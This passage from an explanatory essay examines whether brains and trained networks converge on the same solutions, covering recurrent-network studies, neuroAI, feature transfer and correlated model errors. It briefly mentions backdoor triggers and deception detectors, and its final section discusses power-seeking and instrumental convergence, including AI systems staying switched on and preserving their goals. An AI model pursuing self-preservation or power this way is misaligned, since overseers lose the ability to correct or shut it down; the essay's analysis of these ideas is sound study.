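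Some of the J-space's contents seem to come from the training text. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English word "big" was active in its middle layers, and replacing it with "long" changed the Chinese answer to match. A system that had learned mostly from Chinese would presumably not use English as an intermediate step.

In another test, the researchers told the model not to think about something while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. The word "damn" also appeared there in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the model was trained as an assistant. As with Dennett's aliens and their numerals, there is no reason for every good reasoner to mark a failure with an English swear word, so human writing is the obvious source. But the lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, so even a more general signal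 of failure would appear as some word. The researchers also haven't shown that the failure itself causes the signal.

Untrained models provide a partial check on brain scores. They haven't learned from any text, so such learning can't explain what they predict, but the comparison by Lin and colleagues suggests that much of their predictive success comes from having many dimensions. The model trained on 100 million words shows that the match doesn't require an enormous amount of text, but its training text also came from people.

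A better test of the workspace would use a network that has never learned from human writing. Some of the Othello networks learned from artificial games, so this is possible. The lens would then return moves instead of words. The network would need tasks that require it to reuse hidden results in many different ways. If it also developed a small set of widely used representations, human text couldn't be the reason.

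No such test is possible for brain scores in language, because any system that understands a story has to learn the human language it was written in. High scores could show that learning a human language well leads to some brain-like representations, but not that a system which learned about the world in another way would need them.

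## Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Many claims about convergence rest on the argument that few kinds of system could do something as hard as naming the objects in any photograph or continuing any text, so the systems that succeed should be alike. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the set of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. Part of the principle is true by definition, and researchers have recently tried to test or prove the rest.

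### What is true by definition

Cao and Yamins compare the task of sorting photographs into a thousand kinds of object with the task of distinguishing two simple shapes on a plain grey background. An image network could tell the shapes apart in many ways, for example by counting dark pixels if one shape is larger. Each further requirement, such as coping with shadows or a new viewing angle, rules out some of these ways.

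Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. It follows that A can't have more solutions than B. They accept that this principle is a tautology but still think it gives useful advice. Neuroscientists usually study the simplest version of a task, which may have many spurious solutions. Cao and Yamins therefore recommend using difficult, natural tasks from the start, both to train models and to compare them with brains.

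The definition supports a weaker claim than the principle seems to make. It doesn't rank most pairs of tasks by difficulty. For example, neither chess nor face recognition counts as harder, because a system may be able to do either one without the other. The definition also counts solutions without measuring how different they are. Suppose the solutions to an easy task are the numbers 1 to 10, and a harder task leaves only 1 and 10. The average difference between two solutions rises from 3.7 to 9. Whether harder tasks make solutions more alike therefore depends on which solutions the added requirements remove, which the definition doesn't specify.

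The comparison also assumes a fixed type and size of network. If a harder task needs a larger network, that network may have solutions that didn't fit into the smaller one.

### Would success otherwise be a miracle?

Cao and Yamins also argue in the other direction. They say it would be a kind of miracle for networks trained only on labelled photographs to predict activity in a monkey's brain if the two had nothing important in common.

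Philosophers use the same argument to defend science. They say successful theories must be roughly true, because their success would otherwise be miraculous. Howson, also a philosopher, objected that this assumes false theories rarely make successful predictions. Cao and Yamins answer with an example from the philosopher Ronald Giere. When Watson and Crick proposed their model of DNA, scientists knew enough about X-ray photographs to say that a molecule like the model would produce the observed pattern of spots, and that a very different molecule probably wouldn't.

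A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence, as in Wald's test for the coin. If a brain-like network would predict the neurons this well 90% of the time and any other network only 1%, success multiplies the odds that the network is brain-like by 90. If other networks would succeed 45% of the time, success only doubles the odds. Cao and Yamins argue that the ratio is high because their controls, such as untrained networks, predicted the neurons less well. But none of those controls was a network that recognises objects well by a different method, which is the alternative they need to rule out.

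### 3,400 recurrent networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* by training 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks. In the flip-flop task, occasional signals of +1 or −1 arrive on several channels, and the network has to keep outputting the latest signal on each. In delayed discrimination, it has to identify the stronger of two pulses separated by a pause. The other tasks were to produce a wave of a requested frequency and to keep track of position. For each version of a task, the researchers trained 50 networks from different starting weights until all had reached about the same small error.

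They then compared the networks in three ways:

- behaviour: how much the networks' errors varied when a trial, or the pause within it, lasted twice as long as in training
- dynamics: how differently each network's activity at one moment led to its activity at the next. The method fits a linear rule to each network's activity, rotates one rule to match the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining difference
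- weights: how different the connections between units were, after renumbering the units to get the closest match

The researchers made the tasks harder by adding channels (from 3 up to 32 in the flip-flop task), lengthening the pause, or asking for an extra output. Adding channels fits Cao and Yamins's definition, since a network that can handle 32 channels can also handle three. They also varied three other conditions while keeping the task the same.

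| Change | Dynamics | Behaviour on longer trials | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal features from the random ones it started with. Regularisation here means penalties that push many weights to zero or reduce the weights to a few dominant patterns.

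Harder tasks made the networks' moment-to-moment computations more alike but their weights less alike. Huang and colleagues explain this partly by feature learning. The random starting features are no longer enough for harder tasks, so training moves the weights further. Even two networks with the same starting weights would end up about 1.4 times d apart if each moved a distance d in an unrelated direction. Moving further therefore leaves the weights further apart, even if both networks learn the same dynamics.

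The result for dynamics is the best direct evidence for the principle so far. It also held for a task with chaotic activity and, in a smaller test, for another type of recurrent network. However, some of the apparent convergence may come from the measure. As a check, the researchers split each network's activity in half and measured the distance between the two halves. This distance should depend only on noise, but in all four tasks it was smaller for the hardest version than for the easiest. The networks also never became identical, since the distance between different networks was on average about ten times the distance between two halves of the same network.

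Extra channels also make a task harder in an unusual way, by repeating the same small problem many times, whereas recognising objects is hard for other reasons.

The trend did not hold for representations. When Huang and colleagues compared which patterns of activity the networks used, ignoring how one pattern led to the next, harder tasks had no consistent effect. They consider this unsurprising because recurrent networks compute through changes over time. But most comparisons of image networks, language models and brains also ignore those changes, so the study offers little support for those comparisons.

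### When a linear match becomes a match between units

Yamins and Nayebi tried to formalize the principle. Their theorems are mainly about layered networks in which each unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero.

In their terms, two networks are weakly similar at a layer if a linear map turns one network's sums into the other's. They are strongly similar if each unit in one network matches a single unit in the other, apart from scale. Weak similarity normally allows many more differences. If one network's units compute a and b, and another's compute a + b and a − b, a linear map can convert between them, but no unit has a counterpart in the other network.

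The difference shows up after the nonlinearity. In this example, b stays at 1 while a varies.

| Value of a | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU of a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU of b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU of a + b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ReLU of a − b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the network with a and b, the output bends only where a is 0. In the other network, it bends where a is −1 and where a is 1. The next layer adds up these outputs with fixed weights, which can't move a bend. So if the two networks are also weakly similar at the next layer, their bends must be in the same places, which is possible only if the units match one to one.

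The argument applies only to what Yamins and Nayebi call used axes, where an axis is the activity of a single unit. A ReLU unit is used if the task's inputs take its sum across zero and the next layer gives its output some weight. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which a network of this design can do the task to a given accuracy, and let d be the number of units in the layer. If two networks that do the task are weakly similar at this layer and the next, then

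share of units that match ≥ m/d

If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 60, at least 60% of the units must match. The bound does not constrain the other 40. If the layer had 1,000 units and the task still required 60, the guaranteed match would fall to 6%.

Here m measures difficulty, so a harder task guarantees more matching units. Yamins and Nayebi didn't measure m for any real network. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, partly because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests the added units are useful. They propose checking this by removing units or narrowing layers until performance drops.

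### How agreement spreads backwards

The bound m/d assumes that two networks are weakly similar at neighbouring layers. Yamins and Nayebi's other main theorem explains why they might be, starting from weak similarity at the last layer and working backwards.

Each sum in the last layer combines the nonlinear outputs of the layer before. If no unit in that earlier layer is redundant, there is almost always only one set of nonlinear functions that could add up to these sums. Both networks must therefore contain the same set, so their units match. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn, back towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, after a pattern that Thobani and colleagues had found in image networks trained from different random seeds. Those networks were close to a linear match before each nonlinearity, matched less well after it, and matched more closely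 again at the next layer.

They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable". The theorem supports this only under three assumptions.

One condition is that the networks are minimal, meaning no layer contains redundant units. As with Nayebi's theorem about agents, image networks probably don't meet this condition. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that brains might, because spare neurons use energy, but they leave this for others to test.

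The argument also assumes that the weights are generic. It fails for some special combinations of weights, but a network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of having one of them. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so it could favour these combinations. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would, but they haven't ruled it out.

The third is that a linear map connects the networks' last layers. Two networks can give every photograph the same label without such a map. If the map is only approximate, the error can grow at each layer back toward the input. Suppose the error can double at each of five layers of 100 units, and a match counts if it is at least 90% accurate. Yamins and Nayebi's formula then guarantees matches for half the units only when the error at the last layer is below about 0.022. They didn't calculate the real growth rates, so those are unknown.

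The theorem is also hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' result for weights. If all the units in two minimal networks matched, their connections would also have to match, apart from numbering and scale. Yet harder tasks made the weights less alike. Yamins and Nayebi say their theory predicts this, because networks can do the same computation with renumbered, rescaled or redundant units. But Huang and colleagues' measure already allows for renumbering, and their type of unit can't be rescaled without changing the output, except by flipping its sign. Redundant units are therefore the main remaining explanation, but a network that has them isn't minimal.

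A network's spare capacity may matter more than the difficulty of its task. An easy task in a network that is barely large enough can leave as few solutions as a hard task in a big one. Cao and Yamins similarly suggest that researchers who need a simple task could constrain the solutions by making the network smaller.

### The same function with different activity inside

Other results show that a network's function may reveal little about its activity. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, which are simple enough to solve exactly. It finds that two such networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations.

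Both are easy to see in such a network. If the first layer mixes the activity in a reversible way, the second layer can undo the mixing, so the activity changes but the output stays the same. Two networks with the same first layer have the same internal activity, but they will give different outputs if their second layers differ.

This shows that success at a task isn't enough to determine a representation. It doesn't contradict Yamins and Nayebi, whose proof relies on the bends that a nonlinearity creates. Braun and colleagues found that networks have much less freedom when their output must withstand random changes to their weights, and that they then have to use representations specific to the task.

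A network with one unit shows why noise can have this effect. Its output is the input multiplied by two weights, whose product has to be 1. The weights could be 10 and 0.1, or 1 and 1. If noise adds 0.1 to the second weight, the output doubles in the first case but rises by only 10% in the second. Noise therefore makes the balanced network better, though the two are otherwise equally good. So if two systems share a representation, the reason may be that both have to tolerate noise, as brains certainly do.

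Networks trained on the same task can share some features of a solution and differ in others. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. Training scored only the frequency of the units' average activity, so the mechanism could vary. In every network, the slowest rhythm had its own population of units. The networks differed in which units the three faster rhythms shared and in how they switched between those rhythms.

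Biological circuits can also produce the same behavior in different ways. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) cites a 2004 study in which Prinz and colleagues simulated 20 million versions of a small circuit found in crustaceans. Some versions produced the same rhythm even though their connection strengths differed by up to about a hundredfold.

Paclet and Duprat add that counting such solutions doesn't show whether they are interchangeable, so researchers have to test them under new conditions. In an experiment on crabs, two circuits that behaved alike at first behaved differently under one disturbance but not under another.

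Such tests also help with a weakness in Cao and Yamins's claim that solutions to hard tasks differ only in irrelevant ways. If an animal has to cope with the disturbance, the difference between the two circuits is relevant, and the harder task of working in both conditions may rule one of them out. If the animal never encounters the disturbance, both remain good solutions. Researchers can therefore decide which differences are relevant before comparing two systems by listing the conditions in which both have to work.

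### Looking for solutions that training misses

Researchers usually look for alternative solutions by training again with a different random seed. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) show in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* that this can miss a great deal. They trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, varying the seed and the size of the starting weights. On each task, all the networks learned essentially the same solution, which was the one earlier studies reported.

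Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks with an added penalty, which applied if a linear map could predict the first network's activity from the new network's. If they had penalized the reverse prediction instead, a network could have reduced the penalty by keeping the standard solution and adding irrelevant activity. They also left out the activity that directly produces the output, because every network that does the task must share it.

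Networks trained with the penalty found quite different solutions. In one task, the network had to remember an angle and report it after a delay. Ordinary networks used a ring of steady states, much like the ring attractor for heading. In the network trained with the penalty, activity kept rotating during the delay, and the code for the angle rotated with it. In the flip-flop task, ordinary networks stored each combination of signals as a stable state, while those trained with the penalty oscillated and had no stable states.

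The ordinary networks were usually more accurate than the new ones under the conditions they had trained on, and the new networks' flip-flop outputs had small but visible flaws. Under unfamiliar conditions, the new networks were sometimes more accurate. One of them remembered angles clearly better than the ordinary networks when there was a lot of noise and most of the trial was delay, but clearly worse when the delay was short. Whether these tasks have one good solution or several therefore depends on how accurate a solution has to be, and under which conditions.

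### The task or the training method

When 40 networks converge on one solution even though a good alternative exists, the task alone can't explain the convergence. Qian and Pehlevan attribute it to a simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to produce solutions that use as few simple patterns of activity as possible and reuse them where they can. Huh and colleagues also list a simplicity bias as one cause of convergence in large models.

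Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike in dynamics, behaviour and weights. This happened even though a larger network has at least as many solutions, since any solution that fits into a small network also fits into a larger one with the extra units left unused. If training picked evenly among these solutions, larger networks would be expected to vary more. The researchers had to hold the strength of feature learning constant to see the effect clearly, because larger networks normally rely more on their random starting features, which can make their dynamics less alike.

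Even the effect of difficulty may come partly from training. Harder tasks increased feature learning, and stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike even when the task stayed the same. Researchers could separate the effects of difficulty and feature learning by making a task harder while keeping feature learning constant, as Huang and colleagues did when they varied network size.

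In a summary of their study *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), Huang and Rajan advise anyone looking for a shared mechanism to use larger networks, regularisation or harder tasks. This is sensible advice for getting consistent models, but consistency produced by regularisation or network size isn't evidence that the task has only one good solution.

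The same doubt applies to similarities between trained networks and brains. If evolution and learning in animals also favour simple solutions, brains and networks could reach the same solution even if others would work as well, much as Minsky suggested for counting machines. Brains and networks may also favour different solutions. Qian and Pehlevan point to brain recordings in which the activity that holds a memory keeps changing, whereas in ordinary networks it stays steady. They also cite a 2025 study by Pagan and colleagues, in which many networks trained on a decision task covered only one part of the range of solutions compatible with brain recordings.

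Searching for alternative solutions could test the contravariance principle more directly than comparing the solutions that ordinary training finds. If harder tasks leave fewer kinds of solution, a network that has to avoid the standard solution should lose more accuracy as the task gets harder. Qian and Pehlevan suggest trying this with networks that learn many tasks at once, but so far they have searched only on single, fairly simple tasks.

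## What the question decides in designing AI systems

Whether a task has one good solution or many affects at least four decisions about AI systems: whether to copy the brain, whether to study each new model from scratch, whether to rely on a system having concepts that people understand, and whether to let several models check each other's work. Strong convergence on one solution would help with some of these and cause problems for others.

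### Copying the brain or searching

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) gives reasons for AI engineers to study brains. The paper assumes that the space of possible designs is vast, that very few designs would reach human-level intelligence, and that the human brain is the only proof that any would.

Studying the brain can give AI designers ideas for new algorithms. A DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the screen stored some of its past experiences and learned from them again later, an idea that came from theories about how the hippocampus and the neocortex divide the work of memory. Studying the brain can also provide evidence for algorithms that engineers already have. If the brain turns out to use one of them, as with dopamine and temporal-difference learning, that algorithm is a plausible part of a general intelligence,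 and more work on it is probably worthwhile even if it doesn't yet work well in software.

Validating an algorithm by finding it in the brain is most useful when the job has only one good solution. Suppose an algorithm is either the only good one for its job or one of ten equally good ones. A brain that does the job well would certainly use it in the first case, but would have only a one in ten chance of using it in the second. Finding it in the brain therefore makes the odds that it is the only good one ten times higher. If it is one of ten, the finding still shows that it can work inside an intelligent system, but engineers could use any of the other nine and do just as well.

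Yet convergence also makes copying the brain less necessary. If a job has only one good solution and training can reach it, training will find it even if nobody has studied how the brain does that job. For example, image networks learn edge detectors without anyone building them in. The brain is then mainly useful for checking what training produced.

This assumes that training can reach the solution. A problem can have a single good solution that is very hard to find, and in that case copying it saves a long search.

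| | Training finds a good solution easily | Training rarely finds one |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of good solution | Copying is unnecessary, but the brain can confirm the result | Copying saves a long search |
| Several kinds | The brain's solution is one option, and another may suit computers better | Copying gives a solution that works, though perhaps not the best one |

Hassabis and colleagues' assumption about the search space puts them in the right-hand column. Richard Sutton, who co-invented temporal-difference learning, argues for the left-hand column in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). According to Sutton, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision began by building in human knowledge. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and methods that used far more computation for search and learning overtook this approach. He concludes that engineers should build in only methods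 for making discoveries, not the discoveries themselves.

Sutton's examples are mostly about how people believe they think, such as a chess player's rules of thumb, rather than how brains work. He also concedes that vision networks still have convolution built in, so they apply the same small filter at every position in the image. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces that design to Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex. So Sutton and Hassabis may both be right, if brains are a good source of learning methods and rough structure while training supplies the content.

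The forum essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* suggests where to draw that line. Automated search is best for programs that take little compute to run but are very complicated. An image classifier fits this description because it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture something as complicated as what trucks look like. A single trial of a learning algorithm may take weeks on a supercomputer, but the algorithm rests on a few simple principles, so people can design it themselves. The Wright brothers likewise took ideas from soaring birds without rerunning the birds' evolution.

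*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes an experiment that supports this division, in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. That region developed edge filters like those of the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. The essay adds that many different learning algorithms produce cortex-like features from suitable data. Such features therefore can't show that the cortex uses a single learning algorithm, although the essay presents this as proof that it does.

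### Where copying could still pay

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, argue for copying more than learning methods. Animals are born with most of the skills they need or pick them up quickly, because evolution has already done much of the optimization, and the researchers want AI to build on that work. Their proposed goal is an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam.

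The 2026 paper, which came out of a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation, lists three weaknesses of current AI. It is bad at dealing with the physical world, it mostly stops learning after training, and it uses too much energy and data. According to Zador and colleagues, training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, while a brain runs on 20 watts. At that rate, a brain would need about 285,000 years to use as much. (The comparison flatters the brain, because one trained model can serve millions of people, and the figure leaves out what evolution cost.)

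Copying biology looks most promising where a machine faces the same constraints as an animal. When a person's head moves, a reflex steadies the eyes within about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to take part. If new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum recalibrates it over hours or days. A robot also has to react faster than its planning system can, so it makes sense to give it both a fast reflex and a slower system that recalibrates the reflex. Current hardware limits the benefit of copying the way neurons save energy by firing rarely. Graphics processors are built for dense calculation, so engineers would need new chips to get the full benefit.

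Some predictions that AI would need the brain's structure have held up poorly. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) called training networks from a blank slate "likely an infeasible path" to more general, human-like intelligence. Zador and colleagues themselves now write that language models pass professional exams and solve open problems in mathematics. They still maintain that AI can't clear a dinner table, so AI may yet need the brain's structure for physical skills.

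In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) think that engineers should look beyond brains to living things in general. Their examples include tadpoles with an eye transplanted to the tail. The eye's nerve connects to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the animals can learn visual tasks without any further evolution. This ability can't depend on one exact wiring diagram, so copying a normal tadpole's wiring wouldn't reproduce it.

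Engineers could also copy an animal's experience instead of its brain. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue that brains and networks become alike because both have to make compact predictions in changing surroundings. A shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, needs another exception for each new setting. Suppose the shortcut takes 10 units of memory plus 5 for each setting, while a description of the cow itself takes 40. The shortcut uses less memory for up to five settings, the two are equal for six, and the description uses less for seven or more.

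If this is right, varied training would do more than brain-like wiring to produce brain-like features. A proposed test keeps the architecture fixed and varies the changes a network is exposed to in training. The rival hypothesis is that shared images, tasks and architecture already explain the resemblance between networks and brains.

### Independent designs or copies

Many of today's language models have very similar architectures, but much of the similarity comes from copying. A design and its copies should count as one discovery when judging whether engineers have independently converged on the best architecture. Sebastian Raschka, who compares the designs of models with public weights, found that Mistral 3 Large has the same architecture as DeepSeek V3, except that its experts (parts of the network, only a few of which process any given token) are twice as large and half as numerous.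 Kimi K2 is an enlarged version of the same design, and GLM-5 adopted two of DeepSeek's attention methods. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) describes the architecture of Ember-1 as inherited from Kimi K3.

Companies test the designs they copy, so a design's popularity shows that it works well, but not that it is the only one that would. In one model, the company MiniMax used a form of attention that takes less computation than the standard form. It returned to the standard form in its next model because the lighter one was less accurate at reasoning and long exchanges. The Kimi team then released a model that relied mainly on another lighter form. Nemotron 3 Super, which uses standard attention in only a few layers, scores about as well as GPT-OSS 120B, a transformer of the same size. So there seem to be several good solutions for a model's architecture.

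Designs less similar to transformers have been explored much less. Zador and colleagues point out that nearly all the industry's investment goes into transformers that learn from fixed collections of data. As with the QWERTY keyboard, transformers may dominate partly because people have already invested so much in them.

### Carrying findings over to the next model

AI companies often replace their models within months, so a finding about one model's internals is much more useful if it also holds for the next. For example, someone who had studied one of the networks that learned modular addition would know to look for waves in another, but would still have to find out which frequencies it used.

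In 2025, several groups tried to transfer findings between language models by translating one model's activity into another's. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) worked with steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Some vectors made a model refuse harmful requests, and others disabled a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A small network translated these vectors for use in another model, where they had similar effects. The experiments covered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

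In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) got good results with a simpler translation, a linear map plus a constant. They also used it to transfer sparse autoencoders, the main tool for listing a model's features. These work much like Olshausen and Field's code for photographs, describing each state of the model as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Starting from a small model's sparse autoencoder could halve the computation needed to train one for a larger model. Some kinds of feature transferred better than others.

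Different architectures also learn similar features to some extent. In *Towards Universality* (2025), Wang, Ge and colleagues compared transformers with Mamba, a design without attention, and found that most features in one had a similar counterpart in the other. Both had a circuit for continuing repeated text, but Mamba stored information about each token one position later. An engineer who looked for Mamba's circuit at the same positions as the transformer's would miss it.

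The lists are less stable than these results suggest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders several times on the same model, changing only the random seed. In one case, with about 131,000 features in each list, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. So if two models' lists differ, the cause may be a difference between the models or only the random seed. To interpret the overlap between two models' lists, researchers need the overlap between runs on the same model as an upper limit and the overlap expected by chance as a lower one.

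The 2026 evidence described earlier is also mixed. Some of Anthropic's workspace findings held up in another model, but Usama and Chang's classifier barely beat guessing on other models. General findings and methods seem to transfer better than specific detectors.

For safety, a company might want to reuse one model's deception detector on a new model by translating between the two models' internal representations. A translation that works on ordinary text may still fail in the rare situations the detector is for, because the engineers fitted the translation without examples of those situations. They would have to test the detector again on each new model, though they could save some of the work of building it.

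### Concepts that people can understand

Interpreting an AI system would be easier if it used the same concepts as people. John Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) gives a reason to expect that it would. Most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. A litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effect on distant things depends on little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth proposes that the concepts people use are summaries like these, and that a wide variety of other minds would learn roughly the same ones.

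Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved part of this in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities an agent infers but doesn't observe. The proof depends on two conditions:

- mediation: once the latent variable is known, one part of the observations says nothing more about the other
- redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent variable

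If someone tosses a coin with an unknown bias 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon, the bias comes close to meeting both conditions. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the afternoon's tosses from the morning's. Either set alone is usually enough to estimate the chance of heads to within about three percentage points.

The central step of the proof assumes that Alice's variable meets the redundancy condition and Bob's meets the mediation condition. Alice can work out her variable from either the morning or the afternoon, and both give the same value. But once Bob's variable is fixed, the morning and the afternoon are independent. Two independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so fixing Bob's variable also fixes Alice's. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

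With only ten tosses in each half, redundancy would fail, because ten tosses give little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions can guarantee a translation. They don't show that everyday concepts such as "tree" or "fairness" meet the conditions, or that the translation is simple enough for a person to follow.

The agents also have to make the same predictions, which excludes AI systems that know more than people do, such as DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and it plays better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't.

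Researchers compared the moves that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected, and looked for directions in the network's activity that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it described AlphaZero's games better than human ones and if they could teach it to a weaker version of the network using examples. Then they gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new positions. All four did better than they had before seeing AlphaZero's moves.

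This counts against the idea that AI systems will use only concepts people already have, since these ideas had not become a normal part of human play even after centuries of chess. But it supports the weaker hope that people can learn some of a system's concepts even if they don't share them at first.

The evidence for that is thin too. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of their improvement came from practice. The researchers had also discarded concepts they couldn't teach to another network, so the study provides little evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people. The players were also among the best in the world, so the results may not apply to other people.

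### Whether several models fail independently

Engineers can ask several models the same question and take a majority vote. If five models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time, but only 80% if they all make the same mistakes. Convergence could therefore make models worse at checking each other, even as it helps researchers transfer findings between them.

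*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors. Models with a common origin also tended to make the same errors. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

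The most striking pair was a Google model and one from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they agreed on 99.87% of those. No public information connects the two, but agreement that close is hard to explain unless they share training data or one derives from the other. Buying models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

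*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. If the models had picked among the nine wrong options at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Such questions may contain a very tempting mistake, or the official answer may be wrong. Faulty answer keys would make good models' errors look more alike, because models that agreed on the right answer would all be marked wrong.

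In a more recent test on Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The 87% is better evidence of shared errors than the vote's lower score, because a vote can also lose to the best model just because the other voters are weaker.

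In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the study's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer, and it is no use to anyone who can't tell which model is right.

Even the best methods can fail together. Wald's test for the coin gives the wrong answer about 3% of the time. If two people run it on the same tosses, they always get the same answer, so the second person adds nothing. If each tosses the coin separately, both are wrong only about 0.1% of the time. The method is the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the independent evidence. Asking a second model the same question may likewise add much less than an independent check would. An engineer who wants a reliable check should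 therefore give the second model different sources, or use another kind of check, such as running the code that a model has written.

### Shared methods and different goals

None of this settles what an AI system will try to achieve. Two systems could use the same methods, and even the same concepts, for opposite purposes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a system that is brilliant at planning could have making paperclips as its only goal.

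In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2022) object that arguments about dangerous AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at reaching given goals. But a system that could outwit people in every area would need general intelligence, which might include the ability to question its own goals. This is a fair challenge to arguments that switch between the two senses. Still, being able to question a goal doesn't give a system a reason to drop it. If the system judges its goals by other things it wants, the result depends on what those things are.

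The thesis is also only about what is possible, not which goals training is likely to produce, so it isn't enough to show that a particular system will have bad goals.

Bostrom's second claim, known as instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A system with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of curing diseases both do better if they keep running, keep their goals and acquire resources. Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

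Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this for certain simplified environments in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose a robot has to choose between a door to a single room, where it must stay, and a door to a hallway with three rooms. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be its goal, the hallway is the right choice three times out of four. Being switched off is like entering the single room, because it rules out the other options.

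In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) used decision theory to examine the argument. He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires is somewhat biased toward preserving its desires and keeping its options open, but not toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He thinks these biases give at most weak support to predictions of catastrophe. The result also depends on which goals are likely. If a robot doesn't care which of the hallway's three rooms it is in, the hallway is the right choice only half the time. Training doesn't pick goals at random, so the argument needs evidence about the goals that training produces.

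Even if instrumental convergence is right, shared intermediate goals reveal little about final goals. If a system that wants to help people and one that doesn't would both try to stay switched on, seeing a system try to do so is little evidence of which kind it is.

The methods described in earlier sections also leave the goal open. A mint and a forger could both use Wald's test to sort coins, differing only in which errors they tolerate and what they do with the result. A temporal-difference learner uses the same equation whatever counts as reward. The world model that Richens and colleagues recover from an agent's choices doesn't include which outcomes the agent prefers. Goals do influence what a system learns, since a system with narrow aims can ignore much of the world, but a system that can pursue many goals needs much the same knowledge for all of them.

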